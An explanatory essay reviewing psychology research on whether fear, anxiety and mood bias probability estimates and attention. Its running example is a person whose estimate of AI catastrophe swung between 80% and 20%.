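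Garrett and Sharot attributed the result for pleasant events to the choice of events, most of which had low frequencies. If the true figure is 10%, a guess can be up to 90 points too high but only 10 points too low. Downward revisions will therefore tend to be larger even if nobody is biased, and for pleasant events those are responses to bad news. Garrett and Sharot ran a new study of 142 people, using events with frequencies centred on 50%. For unpleasant events, people moved their estimates by an average of 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad, compared with 8.7 and 7.8 for pleasant events.

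*Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) tested events that people feel neutral about and so have no motive to believe are unlikely. Its three studies, with 300 people in total, still found what looked like the same bias. The results also varied with the sample and the method of analysis, in ways the researchers couldn't interpret.

Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, responded with a study of 100 people that used neutral events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. Their main analysis found no bias. They also pointed out that Burton and colleagues had run a fourth experiment, with 200 people, and left it out of their combined results. When Garrett and Sharot added it, three of the four measures they checked were no longer statistically significant.

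But those three measures only just missed significance. Garrett and Sharot's own results also varied by method. Two methods showed a bias in the opposite direction, and one showed the bias Burton and colleagues had reported. That supports Burton and colleagues' complaint that the result depends too much on how researchers analyse the task.

The dispute weakens the London experiment less than one might think, because Garrett and colleagues chose at random who would expect to give a speech. A fault in the task that makes everyone look optimistic should have affected both groups, so it doesn't easily explain why only the calm group looked that way. But if calm people only appear to favour good news, they had no bias for the threat of a speech to remove. The threat instead made people react more strongly to bad news than unbiased people do, and may have left them too pessimistic.

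### Anxiety that lowers estimates

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) found in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* that anxiety can push beliefs down. Ruth's friend and the people who defend her 80% can both miss this by assuming that fear could only have raised her estimate. The paper reports five experiments with 1,714 people in total. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. Participants could win money for accurate answers, but their answers did not affect whether they got a shock.

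People were right 72.3% of the time when the patch was safe and 68.6% when it signalled a shock. Their reported confidence shifted by a similar amount, so they apparently believed their answers.

The next three experiments replaced the shocks with possible losses of money, and the gaps in accuracy were about 17, 4 and 8 points. Across all four experiments, people recognised 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. In the fifth, some participants could lose money from a sum they already had and others could gain money, with the same possible earnings. The threat of loss produced a gap of about 14 points, while the chance of a gain produced one of about 5 points in the pessimistic direction.

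The gap grew when the patterns were harder to make out. In the experiment with shocks, it was about 8 points for the hardest patches and about 2.5 for the others. Raising the prize for accuracy from €1 to €20 for the striped patches, or from 10p to £8 in the first experiment with losses, made no clear difference, even though people offered £8 took longer and said they concentrated harder.

Payment helped only when people could get better evidence by trying harder. In the fourth experiment, they had up to forty seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, which was long enough to count them. People who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking. Among those who sometimes counted, a larger prize reduced wishful thinking.

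Ruth's 80% may therefore be lower than the estimate she would have reached with less fear, because she had a motive to choose the more comforting interpretation of any ambiguous argument. Her later calm may also have been a result of the 20% and not its cause, if she talked herself into a lower number and then slept better.

Anxious people don't necessarily judge worse overall. The wish to be safe led people to miss threatening patterns, but it also helped them recognise safe ones, and the threat of loss didn't reduce accuracy across all rounds combined. Some participants showed the opposite bias and were better at recognising the threatening patterns. It's also uncertain whether anxiety caused the wishful thinking. More anxious participants tended to show more of it, but the link was weak, and raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious without clearly increasing their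 wishful thinking.

### Feeling terrible and being right

Some people who expect AI to kill everyone have argued against treating strong feelings as a sign of error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the best known of them, argues in *Feeling Rational* that rational people can have strong emotions. He considers an emotion mistaken if it rests on a false belief and appropriate if it fits the facts. LessWrong Wiki's *Emotion*, a page from the website where Yudkowsky and others discuss reasoning and AI, gives the example of an iron approaching your face. You are wrong to be afraid if you mistake a cool iron for a hot one, and wrong to be calm if you mistake a hot iron for a cool one.

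This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses Ruth's 80% just because she was upset when she wrote it down, but it doesn't establish which number she should believe. The wiki's advice is to evaluate beliefs first and then arrive at emotions, and Ruth doesn't yet know whether the danger is real. Fear also isn't a reason to raise an estimate, since that would count the arguments behind it twice.

A person can also hold a high estimate calmly. Yudkowsky has since written about how he copes with expecting the end of the world, and his advice includes not making a drama of it or making it about oneself. Ruby (2025), in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, thinks the chance that things go well may be only 3% or 5%, and compares this to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone has it. In Ruby's view, it is appropriate to feel awful about this, and people can tolerate almost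 any emotion. They can become calm by no longer fighting the feeling, without lowering their estimate.

Ruby thinks it's legitimate to feel better by changing the world or making your beliefs truer, but not by believing something false because it is pleasant, or by distracting yourself so thoroughly that you might as well not believe the upsetting thing. A commenter under *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* adds that people who avoid thinking about how high p(doom) is, because they don't want to be sad, end up working on things that don't reduce it.

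If Ruby is right, calming down gave Ruth no reason to lower her estimate from 80% to 20%. To justify the change, she would have to point to something she had since learned about AI or a mistake in her earlier reasoning.

However, the comparison with terminal illness assumes an answer to the question Ruth is asking. A doctor bases a prognosis on the records of many earlier patients, and one of Ruby's readers objects that there are no such records for AI catastrophe. Another thinks some of the effort people put into holding on to a high estimate sounds like obsessive-compulsive disorder.

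Ruby also gives several reasons to distrust a high estimate. Depression seems to make all predictions gloomier. People find uncertainty hard to bear, so they may be tempted to settle on certain doom, and someone who already expects the worst has less to fear from bad news. Ruby also warns against something like treating mood as information, as when someone is so angry about a stolen lunch that he feels sure which colleague took it.

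### Alarms that ring too often

Fear could also be useful without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. Randolph Nesse, an evolutionary psychiatrist, compares it to a smoke detector. It makes sense to build detectors so sensitive that burnt toast sets them off, because missing a real fire can be fatal. Nesse argues that natural selection shaped anxiety in the same way, since running from the sound of wind in the grass does far less harm than ignoring a lion.

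Suppose each alarm from a smoke detector takes an hour of your time, and a fire you aren't warned about is as bad for you as losing 1,000 hours. The alarm is worth having whenever the chance of a fire is above one in a thousand. If it rings at just above that level, nearly 999 of every 1,000 alarms will be false, and you will still be better off with the detector. But if you conclude each time that your kitchen is probably on fire, you will nearly always be wrong.

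If Ruth's fear works like this, it may have helped her by making her stop and read about AI, even if the chance of catastrophe is only 2%. But she would have felt the same fear if the chance were 80%, so she can't use it to judge which number is closer to the truth.

Garrett and colleagues, who threatened people with having to give a speech, similarly suggest that caution is useful in a dangerous place and optimism is useful in a safe one, where it encourages people to explore and improves their wellbeing. Both could be useful even if they distort people's beliefs, so their usefulness is no evidence for either Ruth's 80% when she is afraid or her 20% when she is calm.

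Nesse's argument also depends on false alarms doing little harm. Leaving the house because of burnt toast takes a few minutes, but Ruth lost a week's sleep. And people can act on an alarm without believing it, as the man who is terrified of flying does when he takes the train.

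## The case that mood matters too little to decide the question

A sceptic would say that Ruth's friend and the people who defend her 80% estimate both exaggerate the effect of fear. On this view, the famous effects of emotion on judgment came from small studies, and several related findings disappeared when researchers tested them on more people. What people have read and can remember affects their estimates more than their mood does.

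In some of the studies in this dispute, people estimate how likely something is, while in others they decide whether to take a gamble. The gambling studies are only indirect evidence for Ruth, who wants to know about judged probability. Fear can change what people do without changing what they believe, as it does for the man who is terrified of flying.

### Repeating Lerner and Keltner's studies with 780 people

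Lerner and Keltner found in four studies published in 2001 that fearful people are more pessimistic than angry people. Three of the studies measured how prone people were to each emotion, in samples of 75, 601 and 118. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated those three as one online survey of 780 American adults. It was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before data collection, so the researchers couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the best result.

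Participants filled in questionnaires about how fearful, angry and happy they generally were. They then compared their chances of 23 events, such as developing cancer or getting a good job offer, with those of other online workers of the same age and gender. The scale ran from −4 (very much less likely) to 4 (very much more likely). The researchers reversed the scores for bad events, so a higher score always meant more optimism.

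In the accepted manuscript by Lu and colleagues, more fearful people were slightly less optimistic. After allowing for anger and happiness, each extra point on the fear score went with an optimism rating 0.21 points lower for all the events together. For bad events alone, the difference was 0.22 points. Someone more fearful than about five-sixths of the sample would rate their prospects only about 0.17 points lower than an average person would, on a nine-point scale.

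The real link may be stronger, because fearful people also tended to be much less happy. If fear makes people unhappy and unhappiness makes them pessimistic, controlling for happiness removes part of fear's effect. Without that control, the correlation between fear and optimism was −0.39, so fear accounted for about 15% of the variation in optimism.

*Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024) recommended the replication and described its results as mixed. Fearful people were pessimistic about bad events, as Ruth's friend would expect. The framework failed for those events because it predicts that angry people will be optimistic, and they were pessimistic too, with a coefficient of −0.20. The result for anger also makes it less likely that a month of fury at AI companies would have lowered Ruth's estimate, although it concerns people who are often angry rather than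 people who are angry now.

Whether fear matters more for ambiguous events, those whose certainty or controllability is unclear, depends on how the events are sorted. Under Lerner and Keltner's classification, the coefficient was −0.36 for the seven ambiguous events and −0.14 for the other sixteen. AI catastrophe sounds ambiguous, so the friend might want to use the larger figure. But when Lu and colleagues sorted the events again by their own participants' ratings, heart attacks and gum problems no longer counted as ambiguous, and the coefficient was −0.17 for ambiguous events and −0.22 for the others.

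The survey can't show how a temporary bad mood affects people, because the researchers didn't frighten anyone. They left Lerner and Keltner's fourth study, which did induce emotions, for later work. They also asked participants to compare themselves with others, which makes little sense for extinction. If fear had convinced a participant that everyone, including her, was in more danger, her answers might not have changed.

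Participants also chose between two programmes for fighting a pandemic, one with a certain outcome and one that left the number of deaths to chance. Fearful people were no less willing than others to choose the risky programme. In the same 780 people, fear went with gloomier judgments about the future but not with more cautious choices, so finding no effect on choices doesn't rule out an effect on estimates.

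### Effects that failed to replicate

The largest null result concerns choices about risk. An earlier study had found that financial professionals took fewer risks after thinking about a stock market crash than after thinking about a boom, apparently because the crash frightened them. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, tested this online with a broader group of people. Participants imagined living through a crash or a boom, then decided how much of a notional $200 to stake on a bet with a 50% chance of paying back two and a half times the stake.

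It made no difference which one they had imagined. But the task hadn't stirred up much emotion, so the researchers ran three more experiments with material meant to be more frightening. Across all four experiments, with 1,939 people in total, they found no effect of the material on risk taking, even when it changed people's emotions. General mood did seem to matter, because in the experiments where the material affected how good people felt, those who felt better took more risk.

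Alempaki and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a fluke or an overestimate, or that it may hold only for professional investors. We can't infer much about Ruth from any of these explanations, because the experiments measured willingness to take risks. In the version of the bet with known odds, participants could see that their chance of winning was 50%, so fear could do little to change their estimate of it.

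Another failed replication also concerns choices. A large replication project tested the idea that people prefer emotionally attractive options more when the outcome is uncertain, and found a very small difference in the opposite direction. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* reports the result in a public atlas of replication attempts kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research.

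In a 2010 study, Joachim Vosgerau argued that having a stake in an outcome arouses people, and that they mistake this arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. They would then overestimate the chance of things they dread as well as things they hope for. According to FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, De Molière and Harris failed to reproduce his results in 2016, and their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of several studies, found more support for no effect than for an effect.

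This counts against the view of Ruth's friend, who thinks Ruth took her racing heart as evidence about AI. But Vosgerau's claim was about arousal of any kind, pleasant or unpleasant. Even if excitement doesn't make events seem more likely to Ruth, dread might still make her overestimate danger.

The friend's explanation also assumes that people use their mood as information, an idea best known from Schwarz and Clore's rainy-day study. In 2017 Yap and colleagues published nine tests of whether mood changes people's judgments of their own wellbeing, and they did not reliably find the effect. Rating one's life is different from estimating a probability or deciding whether to take a risk. Still, if mood hardly affects people's answers to a vague question about their whole lives, it is less obvious that it strongly affects their answers to one about AI.

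Some related findings have held up. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2022) describes two large studies that replicated the inverse link Finucane and colleagues had reported between judged risks and benefits. The link was strong across three technologies, and some evidence suggested that it can depend on incidental mood. Telling people that a technology had low benefits did not change how risky they thought it was, so that part of the earlier result did not replicate. The studies measured judgments of risk, which are closer to Ruth's question than gambles are.

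None of these failures came from repeating Johnson and Tversky's experiments with sad newspaper stories or Lerner's national survey after September 11. That survey had 973 respondents, so not all the classic studies were small. The sceptic is right that researchers should trust the explanations less than they once did, particularly those about misread arousal and mood, but an effect can be real even if the explanation for it is wrong.

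### How large the effect is on average

Masters et al. (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, still describe four decades of strong evidence that emotions carry over into unrelated decisions about risk. They also note that recent economics experiments have mostly studied choices involving real money rather than people's reports of how risky something seems.

Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020) combined both kinds of study in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, a meta-analysis of 136 results from 50 articles, with 9,544 participants. More fearful people took fewer risks or judged risks to be greater. The pooled correlation was 0.22, a small to moderate effect, but results varied widely, from −0.52 to 0.84. The researchers found little sign that the effect came from journals publishing only the successful studies.

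Forty-three of the results were for judged likelihood, and their average correlation was 0.17. If a frightened group and a calm group were the same size, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that a randomly chosen frightened person gives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen calm person about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if fear had no effect. If estimates within each group typically vary by about 20 percentage points, the frightened group's average would be about 7 points higher.

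An effect of that size would have raised Ruth's estimate from 20% to 27%, about as much as the sad stories would have. The sceptic can accept that fear inflates estimates and still say that something else must explain about 53 of the 60 points between her two numbers.

In Wake and colleagues' data, results for choices varied more than twice as much as results for estimates of risk. That may be why one team finds that fear makes people refuse gambles and another finds no effect.

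The meta-analysis also helps make up for the lack of a neutral group in Lerner's November 2001 survey. Studies that used a neutral comparison group had an average correlation of 0.25, while those that used an angry one averaged 0.13. This difference may be due to chance, but if the evidence for fear's effect came mainly from anger making people optimistic, the studies with angry comparison groups should have found the larger effects. These averages mix choices with estimates, which is a problem for Ruth's friend.

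Two other meta-analyses are less useful to her because they study choices rather than estimates. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers, 2022) reviewed 28 experiments. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, it found that anger increased risk taking and found no evidence that fear had an effect. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) combines 114 results from 26 articles on choices about money.

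All of this research concerns incidental emotion, while most of Ruth's fear was about AI itself. *The relationship between risk perceptions and negative emotions in the COVID-19*, a meta-analysis, found that people who saw more risk from the virus also felt worse. But concluding that a virus is dangerous is upsetting, so the link doesn't show that feeling worse raised anyone's estimate of the risk.

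Following people over time can help separate cause from effect. *The relationship between risk perception, anxiety and paranoia* describes a survey of 445 adults in which anxious people judged bad events more likely. Participants' initial anxiety also predicted how harmful they would judge such events to be over the next three months. But someone can come to see extinction as more terrible without thinking it more probable.

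### Remembered deaths against dread

The sceptic also needs to show that something else affects estimates more than feelings do. One candidate is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. The rival explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge a risk by how it makes them feel.

In *How Do People Judge Risks* (2012), Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann tested whether people judge risks by dread or by the deaths they know of. They showed 33 students in Basel pairs of cancers and asked which killed more people in Switzerland each year. The students also reported how many people they knew, or knew of through family and friends, who had died of each cancer. They rated each cancer on twelve characteristics associated with dread, such as whether it is certain to be fatal.

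Where memory and dread both made a prediction, the students' answers agreed with memory 74% of the time and with dread 54% of the time. Their estimates of the number of deaths from each cancer had a correlation of 0.62 with remembered deaths and 0.04 with dread. Memory was also more accurate. It correctly predicted the deadlier cancer in just over 71% of the pairs where it made a prediction, while dread did no better than chance.

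Feelings mattered more when the researchers asked how much public money the government should spend to save one person from dying of each cancer. Dread then predicted the answers about as well as memory did. Asking about one person's life seems to bring in feelings that asking about yearly deaths does not. A frightened person might therefore want to spend far more on AI safety while giving nearly the same probability of catastrophe as before.

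A second study, with 85 students and 41 causes of death, found a larger role for feelings. The researchers also asked directly how much dread each cause of death evoked. That rating helped to predict estimates of yearly deaths, with a weight of 0.43, compared with 0.66 for remembered deaths. The twelve characteristics added almost nothing, so the first study may have underestimated the role of feelings by measuring dread indirectly.

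The second study also counts against the sceptic, because deaths that students remembered from news, films and novels had very little influence on their estimates. The students recalled an average of about 126 flood deaths from these sources, but their median estimate of yearly flood deaths in Switzerland was 15. They recalled almost no diabetes deaths from the media, yet put the yearly toll at 120. So there is good evidence that deaths among people they know influence people's estimates, but much less evidence that deaths they have read about do. Ruth had mostly read arguments, though, and counting remembered deaths doesn't test how much a good argument changes an estimate.

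Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tested the comparison in an experiment with 143 Americans. Participants considered eleven causes of death, including stomach cancer and car accidents. For each one, they were randomly asked to think of either two or eight people in their social circle who had died of it, and they either saw an unpleasant picture or didn't. They estimated more yearly deaths when asked for eight people than when asked for two, whether or not they saw a picture.

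This was not quite a fair comparison of feeling and memory. The pictures lowered people's feelings by only about one point, from 18.5 to 17.4 on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant). The memory side also had problems. In 62.5% of cases participants couldn't think of anyone, and someone who is asked for eight examples may assume that the cause of death must be common. Efendić also found signs that remembering deaths made people feel worse and that this feeling then raised their estimates. If so, memory and feeling work together, and evidence for one doesn't rule out the other.

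Both studies explain why people think one cause of death is more common than another, but not why the same person would estimate the same cause differently from one month to the next. Someone's dread of leukaemia may hardly vary from week to week, while her anxiety rises and falls with her sleep, and only a change in feeling could explain a change in her estimate.

Memory is also little help with Ruth's question, since nobody knows anyone who died in an AI catastrophe. Pachur and colleagues found that when students' memories gave them no basis for choosing between two cancers, dread helped to predict which one they chose. People may therefore rely more on their feelings when they have no examples to count, as with extinction.

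### Fear that laboratories do not produce

Ruth's friend can reply that we can't infer much about someone in Ruth's state from an average. Suppose fear adds 60 points to the estimates of one person in ten and nothing to anyone else's. The average rise is then only 6 points, even though fear accounts for most of the estimate of each person affected, and Ruth could be one of them.

The fear in these experiments was also mild. Researchers show people a film clip, play them music or ask them to write about a bad memory, and the participants go home a few minutes later. People ask whether they should trust their estimates of catastrophe after a week of terror and ruined sleep, which no ethics committee would let a psychologist cause.

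Wake and colleagues offer some support for this. In studies of people's general level of anxiety, the average correlation was 0.33 when the sample included people with diagnosed anxiety disorders and 0.16 when it did not. If estimates vary by 20 points, a correlation of 0.33 implies a gap of about 14 points, which would take Ruth from 20% to 34%. But a diagnosis usually reflects a lasting problem, while Ruth had one bad week, and these results again include choices as well as estimates.

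They also tested whether studies with larger differences in reported fear had larger differences in risk taking or judgment. Across 53 comparisons, they found no clear relationship (the correlation was 0.11). If fear raised estimates in proportion to its strength, one would expect a stronger correlation.

This counts against the friend's reply, but not heavily. Finding no difference between drivers after one sip of wine and drivers after three wouldn't show that a whole bottle is safe. A week of terror may affect judgment in ways a film clip doesn't, for example through exhaustion. But nobody has measured how large that effect is, and the friend can't assume it is large just because Ruth's estimate fell by 60 points.

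## Whether anxiety narrows attention to threat

Fear could also raise Ruth's estimate by affecting what she notices and which articles she opens. She could fairly weigh every argument she saw and still arrive at 80%, because she saw few of the reassuring ones.

People who say that anxiety narrows attention usually mean two things. One, called attentional bias, is that anxious people notice threats sooner or look at them for longer than others do. The other is that anxious people take in less of everything else. Psychologists have tested these claims in different ways, and either could be true without the other.

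### Taking in less of everything else

The claim that aroused people take in less goes back to Easterbrook's *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (1959), which reviewed about 60 earlier experiments on subjects ranging from hungry rats to typists and telegraph operators. In some of them, people had to follow a moving target while watching for signals off to the side. When they were highly aroused, they followed the target better but responded worse to the signals. Easterbrook concluded that emotion changes how people distribute their attention, but not how much they can take in.

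On this account, narrowing attention helps when everything that matters is central to the task. A driver braking for a child can safely miss the shop signs, but he may also miss a lorry coming from the side.

Under Easterbrook's principle, arousal concentrates attention on whatever is central to the task, which will be a threat only if the task is about a threat. Ruth spent her bad week asking how AI might kill everyone, so the reasons it might not were peripheral. If a teacher had asked her for an essay on both sides, the same arousal might have fixed her attention on both.

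A later account, attentional control theory, makes a different prediction. *Anxiety, Cognitive Biases, and Evaluative Conditioning* describes anxiety as weakening people's control over their attention and making them respond more to whatever stands out, especially threats. Worry also uses up working memory. An anxious person following the target should therefore be easier to distract, at least if the signal at the side looks dangerous. Both accounts fit Ruth's case only because AI catastrophe was both the subject she was working on and the thing most likely to distract her from any other subject.

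### The dot-probe task

Much of the evidence that anxious people notice threats sooner comes from the dot-probe task. The participant looks at the centre of a screen. Two pictures or words, such as an angry face and a neutral one, appear side by side for about half a second. Both vanish, and a small mark appears where one of them was. The participant presses a key as quickly as possible to report the mark.

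After many rounds, the researcher compares the person's average response times. If someone averages 505 milliseconds when the mark replaces the angry face and 520 when it replaces the neutral one, the bias score is 15 milliseconds. The usual explanation is that the person's attention was already on the angry face.

*Threat-related attentional bias in anxious and nonanxious individuals* (2007), by Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues, combined 172 studies that used this and other tasks. The studies covered 2,263 anxious people and 1,768 non-anxious people. The anxious people showed a moderate bias towards threat (an effect size of 0.45 standard deviations), and the others showed none. The bias was about the same size in anxious people with and without a diagnosis, and in children and adults. It appeared even when people weren't aware of having seen the threat.

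Clinicians then developed a treatment that trains anxious people to turn their attention away from threats. In trials of the treatment, they measured patients' bias toward threats before the training began. *A Meta-Analysis of Bias at Baseline in RCTs of Attention Bias Modification* (Kruijt, Parsons and Fox, 2019) pooled these measurements from 13 trials with 1,005 patients. The average bias was 1.8 milliseconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without one unusual trial, it was about zero.

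This is a better test than the older dot-probe studies of patients. Bar-Haim and colleagues found a clear dot-probe bias in people with diagnosed disorders, but that result came from 302 people in 16 small studies. A single study would need 198 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the reported difference between patients and healthy people, and Kruijt and colleagues knew of none near that size. They also point out that journals will publish a treatment trial whether or not the patients were biased at the start, so the trials are less likely to overstate the bias.

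However, the trials had no healthy people for comparison. If healthy people tend to look away from threats, patients who look equally at both pictures would still differ from them. In that case, calm people would be the ones with biased attention, which would help those who defend Ruth's 80% estimate. But the larger meta-analysis found no bias in people who weren't anxious. *Attentional bias towards negative stimuli in healthy individuals* adds that the trials showed the pictures only briefly, so they would have missed a bias that takes longer to develop.

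### Why the scores are so unreliable

The dot-probe task may be a poor measure of attention. A bias score is a small difference between two much larger average reaction times. If chance typically shifts each average by 10 milliseconds, it shifts the difference by about 14, almost as much as the whole bias in the example above.

Researchers check for this by computing a score from half of a person's rounds and comparing it with the score from the other half. A reliability of 1 means the halves agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Psychologists usually want at least 0.70. *Attentional biases to signals of negative information* gives a typical range of −0.26 to 0.35 for the dot-probe task. *No Evidence of Reliability Across 36 Variations of the Emotional Dot-Probe Task* reports that researchers tried 36 versions with different pictures, timings and layouts, using 9,600 participants,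 and found none that was reliable.

Unreliable scores limit the correlation researchers can find between anxiety and attention. If the bias score has a reliability of 0.1 and an anxiety questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, the highest correlation they can expect between the two is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3, even if anxiety and attentional bias are perfectly correlated.

But noise alone doesn't explain the near-zero average in the clinical trials, because random errors largely cancel out across 1,005 patients and a true average bias of 15 milliseconds should still have been visible. The average could also be near zero because some anxious people attend more to threats and others attend less. Zvielli, Bernstein and Koster (2014), in *Dynamics of Attentional Bias to Threat in Anxious Adults*, gave the task to 106 people with high trait anxiety, using angry faces, attacking dogs, snakes, weapons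 and violent scenes. About 34% attended more to threats, 21% attended less, and 34% attended more to some kinds of threat and less to others.

Rodebaugh, Scullin and colleagues (2016), in *Unreliability as a threat to understanding psychopathology*, also found that the usual scores were unreliable. They suggest that the problem may lie in the theory as well as the task, because the scores make sense only if a person's bias is stable, and it may not be. In their data, measures that tracked changes in attention during the task were much more reliable.

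Anxious people may also attend to the specific threat that worries them rather than to threats in general. In *Content specificity of attentional bias to COVID-19 threat-related information in trait anxiety* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2023), people with high trait anxiety turned their attention towards words about COVID-19 and away from words about other dangers. If this holds for AI, Ruth may have noticed every headline about it in her bad week and scrolled past those about floods and wars. However, the finding depends on the same doubtful task.

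### Where anxious people look

Eye trackers avoid some of these problems because they record where a person is looking. Clauss, Gorday and Bardeen (2022) combined results from 40 eye-tracking articles in which people looked freely at pictures. More anxious people were slightly more likely to look at the threatening picture first (a correlation of 0.13) and looked at it for slightly longer (0.15). Anxiety accounts for only about 2% of the differences between people on each measure.

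Anxious people don't necessarily keep looking at threats. *Trait anxiety affects attentional bias to emotional stimuli across time* reports an experiment in which people with high trait anxiety looked at threatening pictures early on, but after about seven seconds avoided them more than other people did. *Eye-tracking evidence of an association between social anxiety and avoidance* describes a study of 104 healthy women in which the more socially anxious women spent less time looking at angry and disgusted faces. The correlations were about −0.3, twice the size of those in the meta-analysis and in the opposite direction.

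Some psychologists think that anxious people notice threats no faster than others do but have more trouble shifting their attention away. Watson, Pearson and Le Pelley (2025), in *Isolating delayed attentional disengagement from biased orienting to signals of threat*, reviewed 58 data sets and judged that most couldn't be used to tell whether people were slow to look away or quick to look. In the 14 sets they could use, with 759 people, anxious people were slower to look away by 0.32 standard deviations.

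People also tend to freeze when they see something frightening, which slows all their responses, including the key press that is supposed to measure attention. When Watson and colleagues kept only the five data sets that ruled this out, which covered 261 people, the effect fell to 0.20 and was no longer statistically significant. They also dispute the common claim that anxious people have trouble looking away. Lingering had no penalty in these tasks, so participants may have been able to look away but not bothered to.

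Anxious people probably pay slightly more attention to a threat in the first moments after it appears, though some pay less. Nearly all of this research concerns trait anxiety rather than a short period of anxiety.

### From milliseconds to days

If Ruth did have a bias of 15 milliseconds and scrolled past 1,000 headlines during the week, she would have given the threatening ones at most 15 seconds of extra attention. Her choices about which links to follow, whether to look for replies and when to stop shaped her week. A quick glance may lead to a long read if she opens the headline she notices first, but an experiment with half-second pictures can't show how often that happens.

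In *Anxiety increases information-seeking in response to large changes*, Charpentier, Cogliati Dezza and colleagues (2022) directly studied the choice to look for information. An earlier version, *Anxiety Selectively Increases Information-Seeking in Response to Large Changes*, reports that they measured trait anxiety in 42 people in one study and made people anxious in another. Anxious people responded more strongly to large changes in their surroundings by seeking more information, but they didn't seek more information in general or favour bad news over good.

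This result fits part of Ruth's story. Learning that AI might kill everyone is a large change for someone who had never thought about it, and an anxious person might well respond with a week of reading. But the result doesn't support the idea that fear made her prefer alarming articles to reassuring ones.

Anxious people may read more widely than usual. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in Russia ran two national surveys and an experiment in which they made people anxious in face-to-face interviews. Anxiety led people to look for more information about whatever worried them, and to get it from new sources. Opponents of the government paid more attention to state media, while its supporters paid more attention to critical media. If Ruth was like them, her bad week may have exposed her to people she normally ignored, including some who think the danger is exaggerated.

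Other evidence suggests that people under stress stop considering their options too soon. In a 1987 experiment, 101 undergraduates solved decision problems on a computer with no time limit, some of them under stress. Those under stress were more likely to answer before they had considered all the options, and they went through the options less systematically, whether or not they could control the source of the stress. How students went through the options was also related to whether they answered correctly, so stopping early seems to have affected their accuracy.

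*Transdiagnostic Anxiety-Related Increases in Information Sampling are Associated With Altered Valuation* (2024) reports the opposite result, that greater anxiety went with gathering more information before making a guess. Adults with and without an anxiety or compulsive disorder did a version of a task with two jars, one holding two-thirds red beads and one-third blue, and the other the reverse. In this task, a researcher picks a jar without saying which, and the participant draws beads from it one at a time, putting each one back, until ready to guess which jar it is.

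These findings may not conflict. A student under stress in a laboratory may want to finish and leave, while someone with an anxiety disorder may prefer a long wait to a wrong guess. A person can also read a lot and still stop too soon. Ruth could have opened fifty articles on how AI might cause extinction and given up, exhausted, before she reached a good reply to them.

### A fair summary of an unfair sample

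The beads also show how a careful reader could reach 80% by noticing only the arguments for catastrophe. A red bead is twice as likely to come from the mostly red jar as from the mostly blue one, so each red bead doubles the odds that you have the mostly red jar, and each blue bead halves them. Suppose Ruth starts at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and every good argument for catastrophe counts as a red bead. Four such arguments take her odds to 0.5, 1, 2 and then 4, which is 80%. Four equally good replies would take her back to 20%.

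If she reads the four arguments and none of the replies, her 80% accurately summarizes what she read but doesn't account for how she came to read it. If a friend draws the beads and shows her only the red ones, she learns nothing from four red beads about which jar she has, because both jars contain red beads. Choosing only the articles that frighten her has much the same effect.

Repetition makes this worse. Ten articles may all repeat one argument, which should count only once, but a frightened reader can easily feel that she has found ten arguments. If people judge risks partly by what they can remember, an unrepresentative sample may keep influencing Ruth long after she closes the articles.

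Calming down doesn't change what she has read. Suppose fear did distort her weighing, so that each of the four arguments tripled her odds when it should have doubled them. She would have reached odds of about 20 to 1, or 95%. Once calm, she might reweigh the same four arguments properly and arrive at 80%. To get from there to 20%, she would need to read the replies to them. If her estimate falls to 20% in a month when she reads nothing new, the replies can't be the reason, even if balanced reading would also have brought her to 20%.

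Calm people also read selectively. After an anxious week of reading alarming articles about AI, Ruth may spend the next month avoiding the subject or opening only reassuring articles, which would skew her evidence the other way. She may also keep reading alarming articles after her fear has passed if the websites she uses keep recommending them.

None of the experiments shows that fear usually leads people to read an unfair sample of the evidence, and the Russian research suggests that it can do the reverse. But Ruth can check her own browser history instead of relying on averages. If she opened forty articles by people who expect catastrophe and two by people who don't, she has a reason to doubt her 80%, however she felt when she wrote it down, and she can correct this by reading more of the other side.

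## Whether frightened forecasts turn out less accurate

Ruth's 80% estimate may have been closer to the truth than her 20% estimate, even if she read an unfair sample of the arguments in her bad week. There are no outcomes for AI catastrophe to check her estimates against, but several teams have compared what anxious or unhappy people expected with what then happened. The expectations concerned terrorism, the people's own worries and everyday events.

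### When a higher number is a better one

Johnson and Tversky's sad newspaper stories may even have improved some estimates. In their first experiment, readers in a neutral mood strongly underestimated the common causes of death, and the sad stories raised estimates for causes of every kind. For example, if a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a reader in a neutral mood would guess 20,000, a sad story that raises his guess to 28,000 makes it more accurate.

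Researchers often score a probability by its squared error, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the true frequency. Suppose a calm person gives an event a 5% chance, and fear raises this to 8.7%. If such events happen 10% of the time, the squared error falls from 0.0025 to about 0.0002. If they happen 3% of the time, it rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0032. Fear improves the forecast if the true frequency is above 6.85%, halfway between the two estimates, and worsens it if the frequency is lower.

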